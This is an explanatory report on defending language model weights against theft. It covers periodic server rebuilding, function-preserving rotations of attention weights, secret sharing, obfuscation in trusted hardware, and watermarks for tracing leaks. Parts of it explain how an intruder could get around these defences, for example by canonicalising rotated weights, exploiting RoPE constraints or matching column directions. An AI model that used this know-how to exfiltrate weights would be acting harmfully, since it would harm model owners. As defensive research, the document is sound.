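| Rebuild | Time to get back in | Theft takes | Success if re-entry adds no risk | Success if each re-entry adds a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 188 days | 83% | 83% |
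| Weekly | 12 hours | 202 days | 82% | 61% |
| Daily | 1 hour | 196 days | 82% | 11% |
| Daily | 12 hours | 376 days | 69% | 2% |

Delay by itself does little, and most of the benefit of rebuilding comes from forcing the intruder to do something noticeable repeatedly. Even when daily rebuilding doubles the length of the theft, the intruder's chance of success falls only from 83% to 69%. An extra 1% risk of detection at each of 376 re-entries lowers it to about 2%. If each re-entry takes an hour, rebuilding adds only eight days to the theft, but the same risk per re-entry still cuts the chance of success to 11%.

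Cho and colleagues give a general reason to expect this. A moving defence makes attackers search more, and the owner can watch for that searching. A freshly rebuilt server should also be easier to watch than an old one, since the owner knows exactly which programs ought to be running on it.

The 1% is a guess, however, and the result is sensitive to it. At 0.1% per re-entry, the intruder's chance of success in the bottom row of the table is 47%. The calculation also treats re-entries as independent, which favours the owner. An intruder who has come back unnoticed a hundred times by the same route has probably found one that the owner's monitoring does not cover. If there is an even chance that the route is not covered, the chance of success in that row rises from 2% to about 35%. To get the benefit in the table, the owner would also have to change the software or the keys between rebuilds.

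Rebuilding also helps much less when the theft is quick. If the service sends images as well as text, the compressed model takes 3.7 days to steal. Daily rebuilding stretches this to a little over a week if re-entry takes 12 hours, and even with the 1% risk the intruder succeeds about 92% of the time.

The main limit of a reset is that the attacker keeps the data already stolen. Suppose the owner notices the intruder on day 300 of the 376-day theft, when about 80% of the compressed model has been copied, and shuts them out for good. Brown and colleagues assume that a partial copy is worth far less than a complete one, so on that assumption the owner has prevented much of the loss. But as long as the owner keeps serving the same weights, anyone who has that 80% and finds another way in needs to steal only the remaining 20%.

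### What the owner pays

Carroll and colleagues note that address shuffling can disrupt legitimate users. Connections can break when an address changes, and programs that expect a server at a fixed address may fail. Sengupta and colleagues report that cloud companies often put off even routine system changes for fear of degrading the service. An owner who hesitates to install a security patch for that reason is unlikely to welcome a defence that constantly changes the system.

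The main drawback of rebuilding servers is lost capacity. According to Bowers and colleagues, restoring an ordinary virtual machine from a clean image takes a couple of minutes. A server that holds Brown and colleagues' example model needs another 48 minutes to load the weights over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. Daily rebuilding would then take each server out of service for 3.3% of the time, and weekly rebuilding for 0.5%. A faster link would reduce both figures.

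Mistakes also become more frequent. A company that rebuilds 100 servers every day carries out 36,500 rebuilds a year. If one in a thousand failed, staff would have a failure to fix about every ten days. The failures would also give an intruder some cover, because staff would be used to unexplained restarts and odd connections. Shacham and colleagues mention a similar burden with randomised programs, which are harder to debug and support.

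These costs look bearable for daily or weekly rebuilds of a model worth tens of millions of dollars. They rise steeply with more frequent rebuilds, which might become necessary if attackers get faster.

### Attackers who need less time

An attacker who automates scanning a network, finding a flaw and getting back in after a rebuild shortens the steps that a moving target defence is meant to prolong. Shacham and colleagues' attack already needed no human effort between guesses and took minutes. AI systems that can carry out longer chains of steps would also automate attacks that used to need a skilled person at every stage. None of the experiments described above tested a moving defence against such a system, so the effect has to be inferred from the models.

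In FlipIt, the longest interval between rebuilds that still deters an attacker is proportional to the cost of a break-in. Suppose the stolen model is worth $78 million to the thief, the reported cost of training GPT-4, and the theft takes 188 days. Each day of access is worth about $415,000. If a break-in costs $1 million, an attacker who learns the timetable gives up when the owner rebuilds more often than every 2.4 days. If automation cuts the cost to $100,000, the owner has to rebuild more often than about every six hours. If there are 100 servers and each takes 48 minutes to rebuild, about 14 are out of service at any moment. The break-in costs are invented, and a government that wants the model for strategic reasons may not give up however much a break-in costs, but the proportional relationship doesn't depend on the particular numbers.

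The password example suggests that when attacks become cheap and resets stay expensive, the defender's best response on cost alone may be to reset rarely and let the attacker have the resource most of the time. That may be tolerable for an email account, but for weights it would mean giving up on rebuilding as a defence, and the owner would do better to spend the money on limiting how much data can leave.

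Faster re-entry also removes nearly all of the delay. If the intruder can get back in within five minutes, daily rebuilding adds less than a day to the 188-day theft. The remaining benefit is the chance of noticing the re-entries, which automation could raise or lower. A program that returns the same way every time is easy to block once someone has spotted it, while a more capable one might try several routes and pick the one least likely to be noticed.

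An owner could rebuild far more often. With hourly rebuilding and a five-minute re-entry, the intruder would have to get back in about 4,900 times, and even a 0.1% risk each time would cut the chance of success below 1%. The ordinary machines that pass requests to the model could keep to this schedule, since they take only minutes to restore. However, Brown and colleagues' intruder is on the server that holds the weights. Each load takes 48 minutes, so that server would be available to customers for only 12 minutes in every hour.

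## Can the weights themselves be kept moving?

To make an intruder's stolen pieces useless, the owner has to change the weights as well as the server. Brown and colleagues tested a method that they credit to a December 2023 document by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. The method relies on function-preserving transformations, which change the weights without changing any of the model's outputs.

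Suppose a toy model multiplies its input by 6 and then by 2. The owner can replace these weights with 4 and 3 without customers noticing, because both pairs multiply the input by 12. A thief who copies the first weight before the change and the second after it gets 6 and 3, which multiply the input by 18.

### Rotating an attention layer

Brown and colleagues apply the idea to attention, the part of a language model that decides how much each token should draw on other tokens. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, $x$. A matrix of weights called $W_Q$ turns one token's list into a "query", and another called $W_K$ turns another token's list into a "key". The model multiplies the query and key number by number and adds up the results to get a score. The higher the score, the more the one token draws on the other. For tokens $i$ and $j$ the score is

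$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top \left(W_Q^\top W_K\right) x_j$$

where $\top$ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns. The two matrices affect the score only through the product $W_Q^\top W_K$. The owner can therefore choose any invertible matrix $O$, meaning one whose effect another matrix $O^{-1}$ can undo, and make the replacements

$$W_Q' = O^{-\top} W_Q, \qquad W_K' = O\,W_K$$

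where $O^{-\top}$ is $O^{-1}$ with its rows and columns swapped. The product stays the same because $O^{-1}$ and $O$ cancel:

$$W_Q'^\top W_K' = W_Q^\top O^{-1} O\, W_K = W_Q^\top W_K$$

Brown and colleagues suggest limiting $O$ to matrices such as rotations, which keep the overall size of the weights the same, but the algebra does not require this restriction.

Here is an example small enough to check by hand. The original weights and their product are

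$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_Q^\top W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

On Monday the owner uses a quarter turn, $O_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$, and the server holds

$$W_Q^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_K^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

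On Tuesday the owner uses a slanting transformation, $O_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$, and the server holds

$$W_Q^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_K^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Either day's pair gives the original product. But a thief who combines Monday's $W_Q$ with Tuesday's $W_K$ gets

$$W_Q^{(1)\top} W_K^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

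The bottom-left number is the score between the tokens $x_i = (0,1)$ and $x_j = (1,0)$. It should be 3 but is 0 in the mixed model, so the stolen layer would ignore a token it should use. The top-right number is the score for the same two tokens with their roles swapped. It should be 0 but is 1, so the layer would use a token it should ignore.

In Brown and colleagues' design, a scheduler picks a new random transformation $O$ at each refresh interval. It applies $O$ to the original weights, wipes the memory of the chips that run the model and loads the new version. Starting from the originals each time keeps rounding errors from building up. The transformation must stay secret because an intruder who learned $O$ could reverse it. With a daily change, the thief in the 188-day text-only example would have 188 pieces of about 600 megabytes, each from a different version of the model.

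Brown and colleagues claim that as the number of pieces approaches the number of neurons in the model, joining them would take as many resources as training the model from scratch. They give no proof or measurement, and 188 pieces is far below the number of neurons in even a small language model. Their design changes only the attention weights. In most large language models, the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, hold more of the weights than attention does. Stolen pieces of those layers would still fit together unless the owner changed those layers too.

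### Why the pieces still fit

In the toy model, changing the weights does not stop a thief who sees both of them on the same day. Every pair the owner uses multiplies the input by 12, so that customers keep getting the same outputs. The thief does not need the owner's original pair, because any pair with that product runs the model equally well.

Brown and colleagues' attacker uses this for canonicalisation, which means converting differently transformed versions of the same weights into one standard form, much as 6/8 and 9/12 both reduce to 3/4. The attacker derives the standard form from the unchanged product, so pieces prepared on different days belong to the same model again. The attacker can do this on the owner's server before sending anything out, because the difficulty is only in sending the weights out, not in reading them. Canonicalisation adds to the computing that the attacker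 has to hide, but Brown and colleagues did not measure how noticeable it would be.

They count the theft as worthwhile if the total computing cost stays well below the cost of training:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T'} \left(\Phi_{\text{comp},t} + \Phi_{\text{align},t}\right) + \Phi_{\text{ft}} < \gamma\,\Phi_{\text{train}}$$

Here $T'$ is the number of refresh intervals that the theft spans. $\Phi_{\text{comp},t}$ and $\Phi_{\text{align},t}$ are the costs of compressing and canonicalising the weights in interval $t$, and $\Phi_{\text{ft}}$ is the cost of repairing the assembled model by further training. $\Phi_{\text{train}}$ is the cost of training the original, and $\gamma$ is a fraction below 1. So a moving target defence only has to make reassembly about as expensive as building a rival model, rather than impossible.

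Canonicalised attention weights need some training before they work again, but tests by Brown and colleagues suggest that a single layer needs little. They put one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, into standard form and inserted it into a smaller model of the same family. The layer became useful again within tens of training steps, and the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, also recovered. Canonicalising every layer and relearning the whole model at once was much harder. They did not rebuild a complete model layer by layer, so the full attack remains undemonstrated.

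That difficulty should give an owner little comfort, because it came from one way of relearning the weights, and a better standard form might leave little to relearn. The owner also cannot expect to find a secret kind of transformation for ordinary attention. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) builds on a theorem showing that, for practically all weights, two attention layers with identical outputs can differ only by the order of their parts and by invertible matrices like $O$. The attacker therefore knows every possible kind of change in advance.

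Brown and colleagues also tried adding noise, small random changes to the weights, so that the standard form would come out slightly wrong. The reconstruction error rose by nearly 50%, but MMLU performance fell by 6%. This is a poor trade because the owner's customers get a worse model, while the rise in error does not show how much worse the stolen model would be. Brown and colleagues also say a sophisticated attacker could easily filter out this kind of noise. They suggest looking for transformations that provably cannot be reversed efficiently, but do not offer one.

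### Models that encode position by rotation

The algebra above leaves out word order. Most current large language models, including Qwen2.5, represent it with rotary position encoding, or RoPE. The model splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point on a plane. It rotates each point by an angle that grows with the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. When the model compares a query and a key, only the difference between their rotation angles matters, so the score reflects how far apart the tokens are.

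This puts a rotation $R(\tau)$, which depends on the distance $\tau$ between the tokens, between the two weight matrices. If the owner makes the same replacements as before, the score becomes

$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top \, O^{-1} R(\tau)\, O \, W_K x_j$$

The rotation $R(\tau)$ is now between $O^{-1}$ and $O$, so they cancel only if $O\,R(\tau) = R(\tau)\,O$ for every distance $\tau$, meaning that applying $O$ before or after the rotation gives the same result.

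Monday's $O_1$ passes this test and Tuesday's $O_2$ fails. At a distance where $R(\tau)$ is a quarter turn, the pair of tokens that used to score 3 scores −1 with the original weights. Monday's weights also give −1, because the order of two rotations of a plane doesn't affect the result, but Tuesday's give −4. An owner who applied an arbitrary $O$ to Qwen2.5 would therefore damage the model.

Brown and colleagues do not discuss this restriction, although their experiments use Qwen2.5. The mistake is easy to make, and *MeRoTune* (2026) points out the same problem in an earlier method for merging models. It also notes that that method's training process would not reveal the error.

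Tran and colleagues worked out that the owner can still choose only one rotation and one change of scale for each pair of numbers in the query and key. In a head (one of the units that compute attention scores side by side) where queries and keys are 128 numbers long, the owner can set 128 numbers freely instead of 16,384. Many models also save memory by letting several query heads share one key head, and the heads in a group then have to share one transformation. By the count in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026), a layer with 12 such heads in two groups has 256 free numbers instead of 196,608.

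Attention's other two matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, allow more freedom. They determine what information a token receives from the tokens it draws on. RoPE does not come between them, so any invertible matrix still works there. *FPTQuant* (van Breugel, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses several transformations of this kind to make models easier to run with low-precision numbers. Most are built into the weights in advance, and those add no work when the model runs.

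The table lists the main changes an owner can make to a model with RoPE. The last column gives a property that each change leaves intact when used alone. An attacker could use that property to match different versions.

| Part of the model | What the owner can change | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key weights | One rotation and scale per pair of numbers | The scores at every distance |
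| Value and output weights | Any invertible matrix per head or group | The product of the two matrices |
| Feed-forward layers | The order of the neurons, and the scale of some weights | The proportions among each neuron's incoming weights |
| Signals between layers | One rotation applied throughout the model | Lengths and angles in the weights that read the signals |

The weights of some models can be moved in even fewer ways. According to van Breugel and colleagues, the query and key rotations stop working if the model normalises queries and keys before applying RoPE and multiplies each number in them by its own learned scale.

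RoPE probably helps the thief overall, because each pair hides only two unknown numbers, though it also complicates the attack. The plain product $W_Q^\top W_K$ no longer determines the scores at every distance, and the thief's standard form has to respect the pairs. An owner could make matching harder by combining all the changes in the table, but nobody appears to have tested how much harder. A thief might also use the same transformations to disturb a watermark.

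### Shares that provably do not fit

Cryptographers have solved a similar problem for short secrets. Secret sharing splits a secret into shares and gives each to a different server, so a thief needs several of them to learn anything. In *Proactive Secret Sharing* (1995), Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues added a regular refresh that replaces all the shares without changing the secret.

An example with two shares shows why old and new shares do not combine. The arithmetic keeps only the last two digits, so 142 counts as 42. The secret is 42, and on Monday server A holds 17 and server B holds 25. On Tuesday the servers pick a random number, say 60. A adds it to its share and gets 77, while B subtracts it and gets 65. The new shares still add up to 42. A thief who copied A's share on Monday and B's on Tuesday has 17 and 65, which add up to 82 instead of 42.

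The thief gets the wrong answer and learns nothing about the secret. If the secret were 50 instead, Monday's shares would have been 17 and 33, and a random number of 68 would again have left B with 65 on Tuesday. Every possible secret from 0 to 99 fits the stolen shares with exactly one random number, and all the random numbers are equally likely, so more computing power does not help the thief.

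The full scheme works with $n$ servers, any $k+1$ of which can rebuild the secret. Each server contributes its own random numbers to the refresh, so no single server controls it. Herzberg and colleagues prove that a thief who never holds more than $k$ shares from the same period learns nothing about the secret, even after breaking into every server at some point. The proof assumes that the servers erase their old shares, that fewer than half of them are compromised in any period, and that the thief cannot break the encryption between servers. For a secret that has to last five years, weekly refreshing cuts the time a thief has to collect $k+1$ shares from five years to one week.

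Rotated weights cannot offer this guarantee, because each version on the server is a complete working model, whereas a single share is a random number. A model server cannot hold only a share, since it needs usable weights to answer customers. If it assembled the weights from shares for each request, the intruder Brown and colleagues describe could read them at that moment.

The alternative is to compute on the shares without assembling them. Herzberg and colleagues mention this approach for digital signatures, where several servers jointly sign a document with a key that none of them holds. Multiplying by a known number is simple. To multiply the secret 42 by 3, server A computes 3 × 17 = 51 and server B computes 3 × 25 = 75. Their sum is 126, or 26 in two digits, which matches 3 × 42.

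But a language model also has steps that do not split up this way, such as replacing negative numbers with zero or turning scores into percentages. The servers would have to exchange messages to carry these out. They could not pool the results of each layer on one machine, because an intruder there could eventually work out the weights from the inputs and outputs. A signature needs one calculation with one short key, whereas a large model needs billions of multiplications or more for each token, with several rounds of messages in every layer. This would be very expensive for a commercial service.

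Proactive secret sharing is more realistic for the stored master copy, because that copy is not used to serve customers. Each share of the weights would be as large as the model, so it would make more sense to encrypt the weights and split only the key into shares.

### Hiding the transformation in trusted hardware

Another option is to disguise the weights so that they work only with a secret kept in an enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), like the one in *AI-MTD*. Researchers have developed this mainly for companies that install models on customers' devices. Running a whole model inside a TEE is slow, so the device's ordinary graphics chip does the heavy multiplications with disguised weights, and the TEE then corrects the results. A thief who copies the weights from the graphics chip gets a model that does not work, whereas a stolen copy of one of Brown and colleagues' rotated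 versions does.

*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong et al., 2025) showed that many of these disguises are weak. To save time, most schemes only shuffle and rescale the columns of each weight matrix. This changes a column's position and length but not its direction, meaning the proportions among its numbers. Companies often make private models by giving a public model extra training, which hardly changes the directions either. In the tests, the directional distance between a private column and its public original averaged 0.0006, compared with 0.80 for the next most similar column. Matching columns by direction was therefore enough to recover the original order of more than 99% of them.

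Wang and colleagues tested five schemes on four models with up to 1.5 billion weights, using seven datasets of images and text. They measured the accuracy of the copy an attacker could build with less than 1% of the training data. The baseline was the copy built by an attacker who could only query a model hidden completely inside the TEE. Without any protection, the attacker's copy was 1.70 times as accurate as the baseline, and with the five schemes it was still 1.67 times as accurate on average.

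Their own scheme, ArrowCloak, mixes a secret combination of columns into every column, which changes the directions as well. This brought the figure down to 1.10. The results for the largest model, GPT2-XL, on a test that asks whether film reviews are positive or negative, show what the protection achieves and costs:

| Protection | Accuracy of the stolen copy | Time per input |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised with the older schemes | 94.7–95.2% | 4.4–6.0 seconds (two schemes timed) |
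| Disguised with ArrowCloak | 60.2% | 6.4 seconds |
| Whole model inside the TEE | 67.0% | 23.3 seconds |

An unprotected model gave the attacker 95.0%, so the older schemes made practically no difference. The timings come from an old desktop computer and are useful only for comparison with each other. Wang and colleagues support ArrowCloak's security by relating it to a well-studied hard problem in cryptography. Their argument assumes that the differences between the public and private weights behave like random noise. Statistical tests did not contradict this assumption, but they don't prove it.

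The attack needs a public model to compare with, and there may be none for a company's most advanced model if it was trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues accept that simpler disguises may be adequate in that case, but these disguises would make a poor moving target defence. Even if the owner shuffled and rescaled the columns every week, each column would keep its direction. A thief could therefore use last week's pieces in place of the public model.

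Changing the secret does matter for schemes whose protection depends on fresh random numbers. Some designs save time by preparing a fixed set of secret values in advance and reusing it. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) shows that this reuse makes them vulnerable.

Newer papers report better results. *LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a statistical weakness in earlier disguises and proposed a mask that covers all the weights. It reports a delay of 1.49 times the normal running time, compared with 112 times for a model entirely inside the TEE, and a stolen copy slightly worse than the paper's baseline. But papers proposing new schemes tend to begin by breaking the previous ones, so a good result against known attacks may not last. *SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes existing schemes as either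 slow with security guarantees or fast but insecure.

A company that runs a model on its own servers may not need a disguise. Some data-centre chips, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own TEE, so the company could keep the weights inside protected hardware while they are in use. Brown and colleagues leave hardware protection out of their scenario, but if it worked as intended, their intruder would have nothing to copy, whether or not the weights were moving. However, researchers have attacked models inside TEEs through side channels, which are indirect signs, such as patterns of memory use, that reveal what a processor is doing.

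## How is an identifying mark written into weights and read back?

An owner who wants to trace a leak has to mark the weights before it happens and keep a record of the marks. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, adapted a list of requirements for such marks from the older practice of watermarking pictures:

- Fidelity: the marked model works as well as the unmarked one.
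- Capacity: the mark holds enough bits.
- Security: nobody without the secret key can find, read or alter the mark.
- Robustness: the mark stays readable after changes such as further training or compression.
- Efficiency: writing and reading are fast.

The owner may change a model's weights to add a mark as long as the model still performs well. The changes don't have to be invisible, as they do in a marked picture, because nobody looks at the weights.

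Tracing also requires every copy to have a different mark, which makes efficiency more important. An owner who rebuilds 100 model servers every week needs 5,200 marks a year. Each mark needs little capacity. Four bits can tell ten recipients apart, and 33 bits can record which of 1,000 servers loaded a copy and in which minute of a ten-year period.

### Training a message into a layer

Uchida and colleagues marked a small network that sorts pictures into ten classes. They chose a layer with 36,864 weights in 64 groups called filters. The order of the filters does not affect the network's output if the next layer is adjusted to match, so they averaged the filters and wrote the message into the 576 averages, $w$. The secret key is a matrix of random numbers, $X$, with one row for each bit. To read bit $j$, the owner computes

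$$\sum_i X_{ji}\, w_i$$

and records a 1 if the result is zero or more, and a 0 if it is negative.

In an unmarked network about half of the bits come out wrong. Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce an error measure $E_0$. Uchida and colleagues added a second measure, $E_R$, which is large when the message reads wrongly, and trained the network to reduce

$$E(w) = E_0(w) + \lambda E_R(w)$$

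where $\lambda$ sets how much the message counts. A network can usually do its job about equally well with many different sets of weights, and the extra term steers training towards a set that spells out the message.

The network with a 256-bit mark misclassified 7.97% of the test pictures, compared with 8.04% for the unmarked one, so the mark did not reduce accuracy. Simpler keys did slightly worse: when each bit depended on a single average, the error was 8.21%, and the mark visibly changed the distribution of the weights, which could alert a thief. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) lists the method among the first to write a message of many bits directly into the weights.

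Uchida and colleagues foresaw that an owner might want a different mark for each recipient, and suggested adding it during a short period of further training. But the owner would then have to train every copy separately and check that each one still behaved properly. Testing one master copy and writing a small mark into each duplicate is more practical for tracing.

One experiment tried to write a 256-bit mark directly into an already trained network, with poor results. The test error rose to 10.57% before all the bits could be read, and a gentler change left about a third of them wrong. However, there were only 576 averages of weights to hold the mark, or about two per bit. One layer of a large language model can have millions of weights, which leaves far more room for a faint mark.

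### Spreading each bit over many weights

Brown and colleagues embed a spread-spectrum watermark directly in finished weights by adding a tiny part of every bit of the mark to each of many secretly chosen weights.

Suppose four weights are 2, −1, 3 and 1, and their secret signs are +, −, − and +. Anyone who knows the signs can read the bit by multiplying each weight by its sign and adding the results. Before marking, the total is 2 + 1 − 3 + 1 = 1. To write a 1, the owner adds 2 to the weights with a plus sign and subtracts 2 from the others. The weights become 4, −3, 1 and 3, and the total rises to 9. To write a 0, the owner does the opposite, and the total falls to −7. When the bit is read, a positive total means 1 and a negative total means 0. Someone who guesses the signs +, +, − and − gets −3 from the original weights and from both marked versions, so they learn nothing about the bit.

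With more weights, the owner can change each one by much less. The owner's changes all push the total the same way, while the original weights are as likely to add to it as to subtract from it and so largely cancel out. The contribution of the changes therefore grows in proportion to the number of weights, and that of the original weights only with its square root.

Brown and colleagues' payload has 128 bits. They describe it in one place as the time and origin of the layer, such as its data centre or server, and in another only as a time. There is room for both, because a time in seconds fits easily into 40 bits. An error-correcting code turns the payload into 511 bits, and padding with zeros brings the total to $L = 640$. The owner picks $R$ weights at random and gives each of them a random sign for every bit. If $b_k$ is $+1$ when bit $k$ is a 1 and $-1$ when it is a 0, and $S_{kj}$ is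 the sign of weight $j$ for that bit, then weight $j$ changes by

$$\Delta w_j = \gamma \sum_{k=1}^{L} b_k S_{kj}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{6\sigma}{\sqrt{R}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights, a measure of their typical size. To read bit $k$, the owner computes

$$r_k = \frac{1}{\gamma R} \sum_{j} W_j S_{kj}$$

from the suspect model's weights $W_j$. A positive result means 1 and a negative result means 0.

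### Why the bits are readable

If nobody has altered the marked weights, the result consists of three parts:

$$r_k = b_k + \frac{1}{\gamma R}\sum_j w_j S_{kj} + \frac{1}{R}\sum_{k' \neq k} b_{k'} \sum_j S_{k'j} S_{kj}$$

The first term is the signal, which is $+1$ or $-1$. The second is noise from the original weights $w_j$. The sum of $R$ weights with random signs is typically about $\sigma\sqrt{R}$, and dividing it by $\gamma R = 6\sigma\sqrt{R}$ gives noise of about 1/6. The noise would have to be six times its usual size to flip a bit.

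The third part is interference from the other 639 bits, which share the same weights. In the four-weight example, the right and wrong signs agreed in exactly two of the four places, so the effects cancelled. Random signs cancel only approximately, which leaves interference of about $\sqrt{639/R}$.

Brown and colleagues do not state $R$, so the table shows what several possible values would imply. The last column assumes normally distributed noise.

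| Weights used ($R$) | Typical change to each | Interference | Chance of misreading a bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.8σ | 0.80 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 1.5σ | 0.25 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.48σ | 0.08 | 1 in 30 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.15σ | 0.025 | 1 in 700 million |

When the mark is spread over 100,000 weights, each one moves by about half a standard deviation. This is a large change for a single weight, but it affects only 1% of the weights in a layer of ten million. Whatever the value of $R$, the squared changes add up to $36 \times 640\,\sigma^2$, or about 0.23% of the sum of the layer's squared weights. A larger $R$ spreads the mark more thinly and reduces interference.

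A change this small seems unlikely to harm a large model much. However, Brown and colleagues do not give benchmark scores with and without the mark, so their evidence on fidelity is weaker than Uchida and colleagues' evidence for a small network.

The mark takes 0.1 seconds to compute on an A100, a data-centre chip, once the weights and data are loaded. Only one layer was marked, on the assumption that others would behave similarly. At the same speed, an owner could mark 100 layers in ten seconds, which is negligible next to the time needed to load a large model. If the owner renewed the marks at every rebuild, a thief who copied different layers in different weeks would have layers marked with different dates. The owner could then work out when the theft began and roughly how it progressed.

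### Correcting misread bits

A mark that identifies a server is useless if one wrong bit changes server 12 to server 13. Error-correcting codes prevent this by adding parity bits. Each parity bit records whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. When some bits are wrong, some parity checks fail, and the pattern of failures shows which bits to flip.

Brown and colleagues use BCH(511,447), an error-correcting code with 447 message bits and 64 parity bits. It takes nine bits to identify one position among 511, so the 64 parity bits can locate and correct about seven errors anywhere in the 511 bits.

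Seven errors in 511 bits is a bit error rate of 1.4%. Brown and colleagues report that the rate stayed below 3% after some further training and that the decoder recovered the whole payload. A rate of 3% would mean about 15 errors, more than the code is guaranteed to correct, and the decoder would often have failed, so the actual rate must have been well below 3%.

The payload fills only 128 of the 447 message bits, and the other 319 are always zero, which helps the owner recognise false readings. The decoder would return a message for about one unmarked model in 10,000 because the bits read from it happened to be close enough to a valid codeword. That message would almost never have zeros in all 319 places. A few dozen zeros would be enough for this check. The owner could make the mark much more tolerant of damage, without making it larger, by using a standard BCH code of the same length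 that carries 130 message bits and corrects 55 errors.

### Keeping the mark out of training's way

Before applying the changes, Brown and colleagues make one correction. They run 2,048 tokens of ordinary text through the model and compute the gradient $g$, which shows how a small change in each selected weight would affect the model's prediction error. Training moves the weights against this gradient. They then remove the part of the mark that lies along it:

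$$\Delta w \leftarrow \Delta w - \frac{g^\top \Delta w}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\, g$$

The corrected mark is orthogonal (at right angles) to the gradient. So, to a first approximation, adding the mark no longer changes the model's error on that text, and a training step along the same gradient does not weaken the mark.

The correction may have little benefit. With 100,000 selected weights, a random mark is already almost at right angles to any given gradient, and typically only about 0.3% of its length lies along that gradient. Later training on other text also follows different gradients. Brown and colleagues do not compare their results with those for an uncorrected mark.

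Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Fingerprinting to Fine-tuning*, write ownership information into the filters of convolutional layers, which are common in image models. They put it in frequency components of the filters that they prove are unchanged by further training under certain conditions. The proof requires the layer's input to contain only low frequencies, so it does not apply directly to the layers of a language model.

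### Using the order of the parts

Reading a spread-spectrum mark requires knowing which weight is which. A thief can move the marked weights by rearranging the neurons, so researchers have looked for marks that do not depend on fixed positions.

Luan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Watermarking of Large Language Models Using Error Correction Codes*, store the message in the order of a layer's neurons. Three interchangeable neurons can be arranged in six orders, so their order can represent a number from 0 to 5. The 8,192 neurons in one feed-forward layer of Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, could in principle represent a far larger number. The owner rearranges the connected weights to match, so the reordering doesn't change the model's outputs (a function-preserving transformation).

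Luan and colleagues count 33 slots in this model, meaning places where they can rearrange parts. One slot is for the numbers that represent each token, and each of the 16 blocks of layers has two, one for its feed-forward neurons and one for its attention heads. Each copy gets a 24-bit identifier, enough for more than ten million copies. A Reed–Solomon code, which corrects whole symbols instead of single bits, then turns the identifier into one symbol per slot. For this model, the code multiplies the identifier by a different secret factor for each slot, using arithmetic in which every multiplication can be undone. One intact slot is therefore enough to identify the copy, provided that whoever reads the mark can tell which slots are damaged.

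To make damage recognisable, the scheme uses only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. If someone shuffles a slot at random, the result will almost certainly not be one of the valid orders, and the reader can ignore that slot. The code can handle

$$2E + S \leq 32$$

where $S$ is the number of slots that the reader knows to be damaged and $E$ the number with damage that looks valid. Undetected damage therefore counts double. The owner could store more information in exchange for some of this protection. With six symbols instead of one, the identifier would have 144 bits, enough for Brown and colleagues' payload, and the code could still cope with 27 slots known to be damaged.

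To read the mark, the owner compares the suspect weights with the originals and pairs their parts so that the total difference is as small as possible. Luan and colleagues prove that this recovers the right order if every pair of original parts differs by more than twice the largest change to any part.

Adding the mark took between 1.4 seconds for the smallest model and 16 seconds for one with 13 billion weights. Reading it took between 7 seconds and almost four minutes. With exact arithmetic, rearranging the parts would not affect the model's answers, but computers round numbers as they add them, so a different order gives slightly different results. In tests on six models, how well each model predicts text hardly changed, but its first choice for the next token changed in about 1% of cases for four models, 0.1% for Llama 2 7B and nearly 8% for Gemma 7B. The altered choices seem to be no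 worse on average, but an owner of a model like Gemma could not expect two marked copies to give identical answers.

### Using quantities that stay the same

In *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tie the mark to an invariant, a quantity that stays the same when the weights are transformed without changing the model's function. They base this invariant on the product of the query and key weights, which a thief can also use to realign rotated weights.

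Suppose the invariant consists of the numbers 2, 1 and −1. The owner takes three other weights from the model, 3, 4 and 7, and changes the last one so that multiplying each weight by the matching number in the invariant and adding the results gives zero. The 7 becomes 10, because 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 − 1 × 10 = 0. A reader who knows which weights to use, and in what order, gets zero, while someone who combines them in the wrong order probably gets a different number.

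In the actual scheme, the owner computes the invariant from the first attention layer and the embeddings of a few tokens. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token in the model. The owner then selects 50 other tokens, shuffles each one's embedding in a secret way and solves equations for 5 to 20 of its numbers so that the totals come to zero. To avoid harming the model, the owner divides the solutions by a large factor, such as 1,000, before storing them. Whoever reads the mark multiplies them by the same factor.

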